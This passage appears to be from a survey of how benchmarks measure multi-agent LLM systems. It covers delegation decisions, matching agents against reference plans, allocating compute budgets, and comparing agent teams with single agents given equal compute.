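*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) judges delegation by the final answer. It defines "delegation intelligence" as the ability to split up a task, decide when and what to delegate, and use the results in the rest of the task. To train this ability, the researchers recorded web-research agents and kept an orchestrator's run only if its final answer was correct. This makes sense for choosing training examples, since runs with bad delegation should fail more often. Used as a score, however,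 it would give full marks to an agent that delegated wastefully but still answered correctly.

How often an agent delegates is not a useful score either. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewed large collections of files under instructions that neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs, against 12% to 13% for the two models that delegated least. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences, because the models that delegated most gained almost nothing from the harness in which they delegated.

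### Missed and needless delegation

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels in advance which tasks call for subagents. Of its 166 office tasks, taken from Toolathlon-Gym and covering areas such as course administration, online shops and academic research, 89 are marked as needing subagents and 77 as simple enough for one agent. Each of the 89 also has a reference plan that sets out which subagents to start, when to start them and what each should do.

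One task is to make a spreadsheet and a slide presentation about five recent papers on language models. The plan divides the work among three waves of subagents, and those in the same wave run in parallel. In the first wave, one subagent reads a guide to writing surveys while another looks for candidate papers. In the second, five subagents read one paper each. In the third, one subagent writes the spreadsheet and another makes the slides.

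The benchmark reports two error rates:

missed delegation = tasks marked as needing subagents where the agent used none / 89

needless delegation = tasks marked as not needing subagents where the agent used some / 77

Both are necessary, because an agent that always delegates never misses a chance to.

A third measure compares the subagents in a run with those in the plan. A language model labels each subagent's job with one of 24 functions, such as searching for papers or writing a spreadsheet, and a program pairs up the jobs that match. Suppose the plan for the migration has nine jobs, the survey and the eight ports. An agent does the survey itself and starts subagents for the eight ports and four other jobs:

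precision = 8/12 ≈ 0.67

recall = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.89 / (0.67 + 0.89) ≈ 0.76

The match compares kinds of work, so a subagent with the right job and poor instructions could still count as a hit.

The table gives the results for eight models. The last column compares each model's success rate on all 166 tasks with its rate in a harness without subagents. Some of these differences come from runs in which the agent could have delegated but did not.

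| Model | Missed delegation | Needless delegation | Match with plans (F1) | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −21.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | +1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +10.2 |
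| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −4.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | +3.6 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest rate of missed delegation only because it delegated in almost every task. It used subagents in 92% of the tasks marked as needing them and 93.5% of the tasks marked as not needing them, so it did not distinguish between the two. Kimi K3 distinguished best, using subagents in 49% of the tasks marked as needing them and 17% of the others.

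Delegation also added $4.20 per task to the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol. When delegating, the model failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone, and Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of these failures to bad results that one subagent passed on to the rest. In a task about teaching assistants' workloads, for example, a subagent examined the data for only a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. Other subagents then built the deliverables from that summary without checking it. The model had solved this task alone in 21 steps.

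These rates depend heavily on the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash delegated needlessly in 9.0% of tasks when the harness offered a general-purpose explorer and coder, and in 57.1% when it offered six specialists, such as a financial analyst and a report builder. All the results in the table come from the version with specialists. Its instructions tell the agent to give each subtask to the closest matching specialist. The instructions also permit delegation of any subtask that produces a checkable result and takes either more than one step of reasoning or several tool calls in a row. Most office tasks contain a subtask like that. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have followed its instructions more literally than the other models did, which is a different fault from misjudging the tasks.

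In at least one case, the agent had hardly any decision to make, because the survey task's description calls it "a multi-agent task" and requires a single subagent to write each file.

### Did the tasks need subagents?

Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the reference plans and required it to follow them. It then delegated in 87 of the 89 tasks marked as needing subagents and in only one of the others, and its match with the plans rose to 92.5%. They compared these runs with a single agent using three indices, on which 50% means that the two did equally well:

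success index = team / (team + single agent)

steps index, cost index = single agent / (team + single agent)

The step count for each wave includes only the subagent that took the most steps, as in the measure that Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2.5. The indices were 49.6% for success, 53.5% for steps and 23.6% for cost. The cost index means that the team cost about 3.2 times as much ((1 − 0.236) / 0.236), and the steps index means that it took 13% fewer steps.

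On the tasks marked as needing subagents, one agent succeeded about as often as a team with a nearly perfect plan, so "needing" is too strong a word. The annotators aimed to run as much work as possible in parallel and to keep bulky research out of the orchestrator's context, and their plans did save some steps. A user who cared more about money than speed would have been right not to delegate. These results come from only one model, though, and some of the cost may come from how elaborate the plans are. For example, the plan for the survey task has subagents read their finished files back and the orchestrator reconcile them afterwards.

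The plans are still useful for finding mistakes. For a task about course enrolment, the plan has subagents collect the course data in parallel and then produce three files in parallel. GLM-5.3 did this and finished in 23 steps, compared with 36 when working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol started four subagents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone.

Ding and colleagues' overall score is harder to defend. It multiplies the match with the plans by the average of the three indices. The run with supplied plans got the highest overall score, 39.1%, even though its average index of 42.2% meant it did worse than a single agent. When Kimi K3 delegated, it beat a single agent on success, steps and cost, with an average index of 52.6%. Its overall score was only 17.9% because its delegations did not resemble the plans. An agent can therefore rank higher by following the plans than by getting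 better results, so the match and the gains should have separate scores.

### When the orchestrator has to delegate

*SwarmBench* does not test the decision to delegate, because its orchestrator cannot use tools or answer a task itself, and the harness hides part of the task from it. The orchestrator can only start subagents, choose one of six smaller models for each, give them instructions and combine their results.

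The benchmark has eight types of task, with 50 tasks of each type, grouped by the stage that should be hardest. Maths problems, file downloads and questions about large sets of documents mainly test decomposition. Paper reviews, failure diagnosis and a treasure hunt test delegation. Long survey articles and large tables of web-search results test how well the orchestrator combines what it gets back.

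The treasure hunt takes place on a 9-by-9 map that is mostly hidden at the start. The orchestrator stays at its base and sends out scouts and carriers. Scouts move quickly, pick up keys and open chests. Only carriers can bring the chests home, and chests left on the map earn nothing. The orchestrator has to change its plan as the scouts discover more of the map. GPT-5.4 did best, with only 10.3% of the available treasure.

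To measure speed, the researchers use two quantities:

parallelism rate = average number of subagents open at once, while any are open

parallelism gain = total time of all model and tool calls / duration of the run

Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. The rate and gain can differ because the rate includes subagents that are open but idle, while the gain includes only time spent on calls.

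The gain is the better measure, but wasted work can still raise it, because it divides the time a run's own work would take in sequence by the time the run took. In the migration, eight agents do 300 minutes of work in 90 minutes, for a gain of 3.3. If two subagents ported each module, the run would still take 90 minutes but contain 540 minutes of work, and the gain would rise to 6. Dividing a single agent's time by the team's time would avoid this.

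A language model also scored each orchestrator's decomposition, delegation and aggregation (combining the results) from 0 to 100. Aggregation was the weakest stage overall, and it was furthest behind on the survey articles and search tables. The scores correlated with a human annotator's at 0.73 to 0.79, which is good enough for a rough comparison. But aggregation happens largely in the orchestrator's reasoning, so the judge has to infer it from what the orchestrator does next. An orchestrator that combined results well without showing it could therefore score too low.

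GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 across the eight task types as an orchestrator, while the best single agent averaged 24.4. This difference does not show how much orchestration helps, because GPT-5.4 never attempted the tasks alone. The single agents were the six smaller models that also serve as subagents. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both as an orchestrator and as a single agent, averaging 33.1 with a team and 23.8 alone. It did better with a team on six of the eight types, but worse on file downloads, which are easy to split up.

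Even that comparison is uneven, because a team can spend more. The researchers ran a further test on four of the types, in which a lone Haiku agent kept revising its work until it had spent as much as the average team. The team still did better on three. But Haiku's team could include the five other models, so the advantage may come partly from those models' abilities.

### Choosing which model gets the work

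An orchestrator that can call several models also has to decide which one should do each subtask. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with eleven models from seven companies. Its tasks come from three older benchmarks: GAIA (questions that require tools), τ-bench (customer service under a company's rules) and BFCL (sequences of function calls). An agent can do all the work itself or call other models up to ten times per task.

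The researchers defined seven skills, such as information retrieval and numerical computation. They used a fifth of the tasks to measure how often each model passed when a task required a given skill. In the main test, a program with fixed rules identifies the skill the agent needed for each delegation. The score is the share of delegations that went to the model with the highest pass rate for that skill.

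Agents that knew only the other models' names chose the best one 14.2% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected from random choice. With a tool for looking up a profile of each model, they chose it 29.5% of the time. The quality of the final results did not change detectably. Gao and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that measured only results would have missed this difference in how the agents delegate.

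The difference is smaller than the doubled rate suggests. Agents could look up the best model, because the profiles contain the same pass rates that determine it, but they still missed it 70% of the time. They also delegated less when they had the tool. The number of delegations in the calculation fell from 339 to 122, and the number that went to the best model fell from about 48 to 36. With so few delegations, better choices could hardly have affected the average result. On τ-bench, agents delegated only 89 times in more than 7,000 runs.

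Information about models seems to matter more when the orchestrator has to delegate everything. *SwarmBench* gave GPT-5.4 notes from earlier runs, including some on what each subagent model did well. Removing the notes on models lowered scores on four task types by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for removing the notes on workflow.

Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would raise success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points. They assume that the agent gives each whole task to the model that is best at the main skill involved, and that this model succeeds as often as it did on the earlier tasks. The estimate is deliberately optimistic. Some of the pass rates come from only about a dozen tasks, and the highest of several noisy rates is usually an overestimate.

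Most of the possible gain comes from replacing weak models with strong ones. MiniMax-M2.5 could go from 17% to 80% on GAIA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at 93%, had almost nothing to gain. Using the strongest model from the start would give much of the improvement without any delegation. A fairer estimate of the gain from delegation would compare perfect delegation with the best single model.

### Rewarding the right subtasks

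None of these scores directly measures whether the orchestrator created the right subtasks. Lyu and colleagues, who had the same objection to Gandhi and colleagues' training rewards, added a reward for each act of delegation:

reward = *R* × (leaves under this delegation / all leaves in the run)

*R* is the success of the whole task, from 0 to 1, and a leaf is an agent that starts no others. Suppose the orchestrator in the migration starts one subagent each for the survey, the debugging and the final check, and a fourth to manage the ports. The fourth starts eight more, which makes eleven leaves in total. If the migration succeeds (*R* = 1), delegating the ports scores 8/11, or 0.73, and delegating the survey scores 1/11, or 0.09, although every port depends on the survey.

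The reward therefore measures how much of the work a delegation covers, which is only loosely related to whether delegating was a good decision. An orchestrator that passed the whole migration to one subagent would receive the maximum reward. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that counting all leaves equally is a limitation and suggest weighting them by importance.

In their experiments, the reward helped on one of two test beds. On TextWorld-Sync, a text game in which agents share one world and compete for resources, the reward raised average success by 4.81 points. Success rose by 17.43 points on the hardest level but fell by 7.62 points on medium tasks. In the crafting game, where the subtasks are more independent, average success fell by 0.53 points. When Lyu and colleagues added the reward to Gandhi and colleagues' original method, it made almost no difference on either test bed. These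 results are averages of three training runs with a small model, so they are only weak evidence that the reward teaches better decomposition.

### The dispute over reference plans

The main objection to scoring agents against a plan is that most tasks have several good solutions. *DynSTEER* (2026) argues that requiring agents to match a single reference path penalises legitimate strategies, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools for complex tasks.

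The problem is worst when the score depends on the exact order of steps. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, gives a simple formula for this:

adherence = positions where the agent's action equals the plan's / positions compared

If an agent makes one extra check and then follows a plan of ten different steps exactly, every planned step is one place late, so the agent's adherence score is zero.

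*OrchestraBench* (2026) argues for scoring structure anyway. Its tasks are small sums with two brackets, and the reference plan has three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always got the right answer, but when it worked out the whole sum in one step, it scored only 0.37 for recovering the plan's intermediate results. The paper defends the low score by saying that such an agent produces "nothing a planner can delegate, audit, or recover from". Intermediate results are important in a refinancing project, where someone may have to find the source of a wrong figure. They are much less important for a sum that the model always gets right, and here the score penalises the more sensible choice.

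Ding and colleagues make reference plans more flexible by comparing responsibilities instead of individual calls, so two subagents that share a subtask count the same as one. This allows for different ways of assigning subtasks to subagents, but not for an agent doing all the work itself. For example, MiniMax-M3 finished a literature survey alone in 48 steps, and the benchmark counts this as missed delegation because the reference plan used parallel subagents.

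*Search-P1* (2026), a method for training search agents, calculates two scores and keeps the higher one. The first is for covering the reference plan's steps in any order, and the second is for carrying out the agent's own plan, multiplied by a rating of that plan. An agent with a better plan than the reference is therefore not penalised for following it, provided the plan is rated highly.

A judge can also check whether a plan would work, even if it differs from the reference. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) fails a plan only for a real defect, such as a missing prerequisite or a step that uses a result not yet produced. Gemini 3 Pro, as the judge, agreed with people on 50 of 54 valid plans that differed from the reference. This answers the objection about alternative plans fairly well, but a workable plan can still be wasteful, for example if it uses twenty subagents for a job that one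 agent would finish sooner.

OrchBench calculates the time and tokens each plan would use, but only in a simulation where the subtasks are given. For real tasks, a benchmark could run each task several times with subagents and several times without, then label it according to which approach did better. Ding and colleagues already have one run of each kind for every task and model. The labels would apply only to the model and harness tested, and the benchmark's builder would still have to decide how many extra tokens a faster result is worth.

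## Measuring how an agent divides its compute

After an orchestrator splits a job, it has to decide how much compute to give each part. *Adaptive compute allocation* means putting tokens, time, repeated attempts or stronger models where they raise the chance of success most. In the migration, the orchestrator could assign one attempt by a small model to the easiest port and several attempts by a stronger model to the hardest.

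As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent has four units of compute for two ports, and both must succeed. Their chances of success depend on the units spent:

| | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy port | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hard port | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both succeed is:

two units each: 0.95 × 0.35 ≈ 0.33

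one unit on the easy port, three on the hard one: 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

The even split loses 12 percentage points through poor allocation alone. Moving one unit to the hard port lowers the easy port's chance by about a twentieth and raises the hard port's by more than two-fifths.

A test with two equally hard ports would not measure this skill if each extra unit of compute helped less than the one before. Suppose each port succeeds with probability 0.50, 0.70 or 0.80 when given one, two or three units. Splitting four units evenly gives a 0.49 chance that both succeed, while splitting them three to one gives 0.40. An agent could therefore get full marks by giving every subtask the same share without looking at any of them. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) found a similar pattern in neural networks that solve routing problems, where the gain from reallocation depended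 on the spread of difficulty.

The hardest part of a task should not always get the most compute. When *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculated the best allocation for a set of maths questions, most of the extra budget went to questions of medium difficulty. The method in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) allocates nothing to some questions. Extra compute doesn't help with a question the model has no chance of solving within the budget, so the theory in *CODA* (2026) is wrong for such questions when it assumes that harder questions gain at least as much from extra compute as easier ones.

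Skipping hard questions makes sense when each answer is scored separately, but the migration needs all eight ports, so its orchestrator cannot skip any. Its subtasks also affect one another. *AgentTTS* (2025) found that the budget for an early subtask changes the best choices for later ones. For example, a more thorough survey could reduce the compute needed for each port.

### Several problems, one budget

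*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives models sets of six problems in maths, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set has three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without difficulty labels. All six share one budget, set at 20% or 80% of what the same model uses without a limit. The budget is measured in tokens for models without tools and in actions for agents. Each correct answer earns a point.

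To find out what each model could have achieved, the researchers also ran it on each problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels. A program tried all 46,656 ways of giving each of the six problems one of those levels or nothing, and kept the best one that fitted the total budget. This allocation beat the model's own result in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. On the tight budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without tools solved an average of 1.38 of six programming problems, compared with 3.12 for the best allocation.

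Models without tools tended to spend their budget in the order the problems appeared. All six models did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random. When agents with tools missed a problem that the best allocation would have given compute to, the most common cause depended on the budget. On the tight budget, it was spending too much on other problems for four of the six models. On the looser one, it was stopping after partial progress for four models.

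Wang and colleagues made three of the models try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. All three then solved more programming problems, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rising from 2.60 to 4.10, but results on maths and abstract reasoning were mixed. The researchers think this is because compiling and testing a program helps an agent decide whether to continue, while a quick attempt at a maths problem often does not.

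Part of the measured gap probably comes from the method. The best allocation relies on success rates from only five runs each, so it favours rates that were high by luck. If a problem's true chance of success were 0.5 at all five levels, the highest of the five estimates would average about 0.75. A gap of 3% or 4%, which Claude Opus 4.8 had on several of the sets with tools, may come entirely from this effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 56% gap is much harder to explain this way.

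Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested planning on its own. A model sees about 30 problems and a budget, usually half of what it would need to attempt them all. Before solving anything, it has to list the problems it will attempt, their order and the tokens for each. A program then checks the plan against one recorded attempt at each problem and calculates:

efficiency = (plan − random order) / (best plan − random order)

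Each term is the number of problems solved. A score of 0 therefore means the plan did as well as a random order, and 1 means it did as well as a plan made with full knowledge of which attempts succeeded and how many tokens they used. Across 30 configurations of 20 models, the average score was 0.10 when the total budget was the only limit. It fell to −0.60 when each attempt also had to stay within the number of tokens allotted to it in the plan.

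The second figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a plan gets nothing for a problem if its estimate is one token short, while the random order requires no estimates. Still, the models' estimates were poor enough that they would have done better without them. Giving every chosen problem an equal share of the tokens recovered 57% of the difference between the two scores.

### Keeping track of the budget and stopping in time

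To divide a budget sensibly, an agent needs a rough estimate of how much is left. Some harnesses provide this. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the harness updates the orchestrator after every tenth of the budget and instructs it to finish when the budget is nearly gone. A benchmark that does this no longer tests whether the agent can track its budget by itself. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) separates tracking a budget from using it well by giving some negotiating agents only the total time at the start and showing others the remaining time at every turn.

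The agent also needs to know how much of its resources the rest of the job will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models without a budget limit, then replayed each run up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible. The four environments were a box-pushing puzzle, web-style research questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

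In all four environments, all five models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still reported that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run the first time the model reported that success was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The real saving would be smaller, because these figures leave out the tokens needed to ask the model for an estimate at every turn.

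Agents tend to err in the other direction when they forecast time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, and each agent overestimated its own running time on most tasks. The two studies used different models and had them forecast different quantities, so their results are compatible. But a benchmark that tests only one kind of budget may mislead readers about how well agents handle another.

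Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents to work for the whole of a stated period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Agents that finished on time did not always use the time well. Of 158 GPT-6 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 included a command to wait after the agent appeared to have finished, and 74 ended with the agent rechecking earlier work.

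Extra time did not change the score on nearly two-thirds of tasks, even though the longest requested duration was typically 16 times the shortest. Such tasks can test whether an agent keeps to the requested time, but not whether it spends that time where it matters. Each agent did each task only once per duration, so some of the score changes on the remaining tasks may be due to chance.

Agents that fail to stop in time can lose work they would otherwise have finished. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a stated budget of 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run, and the harness cut off 21 of 60 runs. Some agents did substantially better when those runs were repeated without the cut-off. But most agents also fell short for reasons unrelated to the budget.

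Training can improve budgeting. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models that saw their total and remaining budget at every turn (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*). Penalties for exceeding the budget led to more successes within budget than rewarding success alone, even at budgets not seen in training. A fixed penalty for any excess generally kept agents within budget most often, while one that grew with the excess most often gave the highest success rate within budget. A benchmark should report both measures, because an agent can stay within budget by giving up early.

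### Paying for stronger tools and reusable ones

An agent can also spend more by using a stronger tool or model. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sets a price for each action: 18 units for a local search, 260 for a deep-research agent and 520 for asking a person. A cheap search is enough for some of the 304 tasks, while others need the research agent or a more expensive model. In a few, the question has a false premise, and the agent should stop.

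A scripted agent that always chose the expensive option, and could read the correct answers after doing so, succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but only 12.2% of those where it should have saved money. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the lower of two success rates, one for tasks where spending more may be necessary and one for tasks where it is wasteful. The three language-model agents that used the priced tools scored at most 7.3% on this measure.

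The researchers also varied the budget for one of these agents, GPT-5.4, from below the cost of the expensive option to above it. Its use of that option rose only from 0% to 3%. Testing at a single budget would not have shown how little the agent responded to the limit.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether agents invest in tools they can reuse. A run has 60 problems of eight types, and the agent can build only three tools, each of which solves every later problem of one type. Three types come up often and the others rarely, so it is usually better to wait until a type comes up again before building a tool for it. When the same sequence was presented as a game about collecting coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 made only 4% of its choices the first time it saw a type. When it had to write working scripts, that share rose to 99%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 24% to 100%. A model that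 allocates well in an abstract planning test may therefore allocate badly while doing real work.

### How to score an allocation

The simplest score is the success rate at a fixed compute budget. It needs only ordinary runs with an enforced limit, but it reflects both how well an agent divides its compute and how capable the underlying model is, so a strong model that wastes half its budget can outscore a weak model that divides its budget perfectly.

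A curve of success against cost, which requires runs at several budgets, shows whether extra spending helps. EdgeBench's progress curves are similar but use hours instead of cost. *AgentBalance* (2025) summarises such a curve by the area under it, which rewards good results at small budgets as well as large ones. The choice of cost unit can change how models rank. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was among the models with the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens on three of eight benchmarks, but between accuracy and dollars on only one. A better curve can come from a better model rather than better allocation of compute.

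Measuring how far a model's result falls short of the best allocation known afterwards isolates allocation more directly, because it compares the model with what the same model could have done. In the worked example, the even split loses 0.12 out of a possible 0.45, or about 26%. On the scale that Al Nazi and Roy Dipta use, the even split scores only 0.07, barely better than chance, because choosing at random among the three possible splits gives an average success rate of 0.32.

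This method requires a success curve for every subtask, which takes many runs. R³-Bench has 300 problems in each area and runs each problem on its own 25 times, for a total of 7,500 runs per model in each area, with or without tools. Even so, each problem gets only five runs per budget level. At a true success rate of 0.5, five runs give a standard error of 0.22, too large to distinguish the hard port's 0.35 from its 0.50. A hundred runs per level would reduce the error to 0.05, but the migration's 11 subtasks would then need 5,500 runs to cover five levels. The curves for the ports would also apply only to surveys of the same quality as the one used to measure them.

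An option that takes less compute is to run the whole task under the same total budget with the agent's own allocation and with a fixed rule such as equal shares, repeating each enough times to compare them. This shows whether the agent's choices are better than a rule that requires no judgement, but not how far they are from the best allocation. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using their recorded runs, and equal shares beat at least three of the six models without tools on the looser budget. But they counted a problem as solved if any of its 25 runs had succeeded within a sixth of the budget, which favours equal shares, so new runs with equal limits would be a fairer test.

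## Comparing teams with a single agent given the same compute

Suppose a team of agents completes the library migration in 60% of runs, and a lone agent completes it in 45%. The team may have done better because it divided up the job, but it may also have used eight times as many tokens, which the lone agent could have used for longer reasoning, more tests or further attempts. A team's score means little without a *single-agent baseline*, the same model doing the same task alone with a stated amount of compute.

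Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

team − one attempt = (team − best alternative) + (best alternative − one attempt)

The best alternative is the highest score achievable with the same compute without agents communicating, whether through longer reasoning or several separate attempts. Only the first bracket is an effect of teamwork.

Results on debate show how much matching compute matters. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. Taking the most common of five independent answers used less compute than the debate and was right 74.7% of the time. In nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons where a team beat a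 single attempt, and 53 of those gains disappeared when the single model could sample several answers.

Some evidence favours debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a top score of 70.0% for debate and 68.7% for voting, with up to about 20 times the compute of one attempt. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, debate scored 1.5 points below voting at equal tokens. Both differences are small, and both come from reasoning questions, which are very different from a two-week software project.

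### What has to be equal

*PACE* lists six resources that a comparison might match: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples and tool calls. Two differently organised systems can't match on all six, but an unequal comparison can still be enough to establish a gain for the team or to rule one out. A team can be credited with a gain only if the single-agent baseline used at least as much of each chosen resource. A gain can be ruled out only if the baseline used no more of each resource and did at least as well. If the team uses more and does better, the result is undetermined.

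Counting the resources takes some care. For a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds, the number of separate attempts that would use the same tokens is:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K* × (*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. The first term is the number of answers, and the second accounts for the tokens agents use to read one another's previous answers. If *r* is 0.5, a debate among five agents over two rounds uses as many tokens as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 attempts, so a vote given the same number of tokens would have 20 answers instead of five.

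Voting also requires answers short enough to match, and no two finished migrations will be identical. For work like this, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline of several independent attempts, followed by one model call that reads them all and produces the final version.

Even "the same number of tokens" is ambiguous, because the limit can cover all tokens or only output tokens. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Members of a team often read the same instructions and documents, so a limit on total tokens mostly penalises a team for rereading, while a limit on output tokens ignores rereading. Yang and Shi limited output tokens and reported other resource use separately.

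### Kim and colleagues: 260 configurations

The largest comparison of this kind is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, using the same prompts and tools throughout. Each model worked in five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without any comparison.
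- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator leads, and the subagents can also exchange messages.

The study has 260 configurations instead of 270 because one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. An earlier version had 180, the figure given in Kim and Liu's (2026) summary for Google, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

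| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | web research | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line jobs | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
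| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points.

The two extremes differ in how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one subagent could look into regulatory news, another into company filings and a third into operations. In PlanCraft, a lone agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Gandhi and colleagues did get their largest gains from delegation in a crafting game, but their hard recipes were seven to nine levels deep and their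 model had been trained to delegate.

Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations and report the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but total tokens evidently differed. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra tokens. The gain on financial analysis may be partly due to those tokens.

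### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the language model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents and various measures of coordination. The part that determines whether more agents help is roughly:

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)

The score is measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, adding agents should do more harm than good.

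There is good reason to expect something like this, since a strong agent leaves a team less to improve, but the 45% figure is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the −0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their best-supported finding because the single agent's score remains significant by itself, but that only shows that models that do well alone also tend to do well in teams.

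The full statistical model explains about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A version with only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost no explanatory power. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random guessing. Those configurations came from benchmarks already used to fit the model, and it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on a new benchmark.

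Kim and colleagues also tested the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. Each combination had only 20 tasks, with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way. They compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which favours teams.

Yang and Shi point out a trap in any such comparison. If a lone agent has a lucky run, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down by the same amount. A graph of gain against single-agent score will therefore slope downwards even if ability makes no difference:

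measured slope = λ × true slope − (1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of the variation in single-agent scores that reflects real differences in ability. If λ is 0.8 and the true slope is zero, the measured slope is −0.2, so the gain from using a team will seem to shrink by two points for every ten extra points the single agent scores. Measuring the single agent's ability on separate runs avoids this false slope.

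Yang and Shi then tested the threshold on customer-service tasks in a preregistered experiment. In these tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records under a company's rules. The agent team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team's output-token limit was 5.0 to 6.3 times what a lone agent typically wrote, depending on the model and task area. Of the 13 combinations of model and task area that passed basic technical checks, the team did worse than the lone agent in 12 and tied in one.

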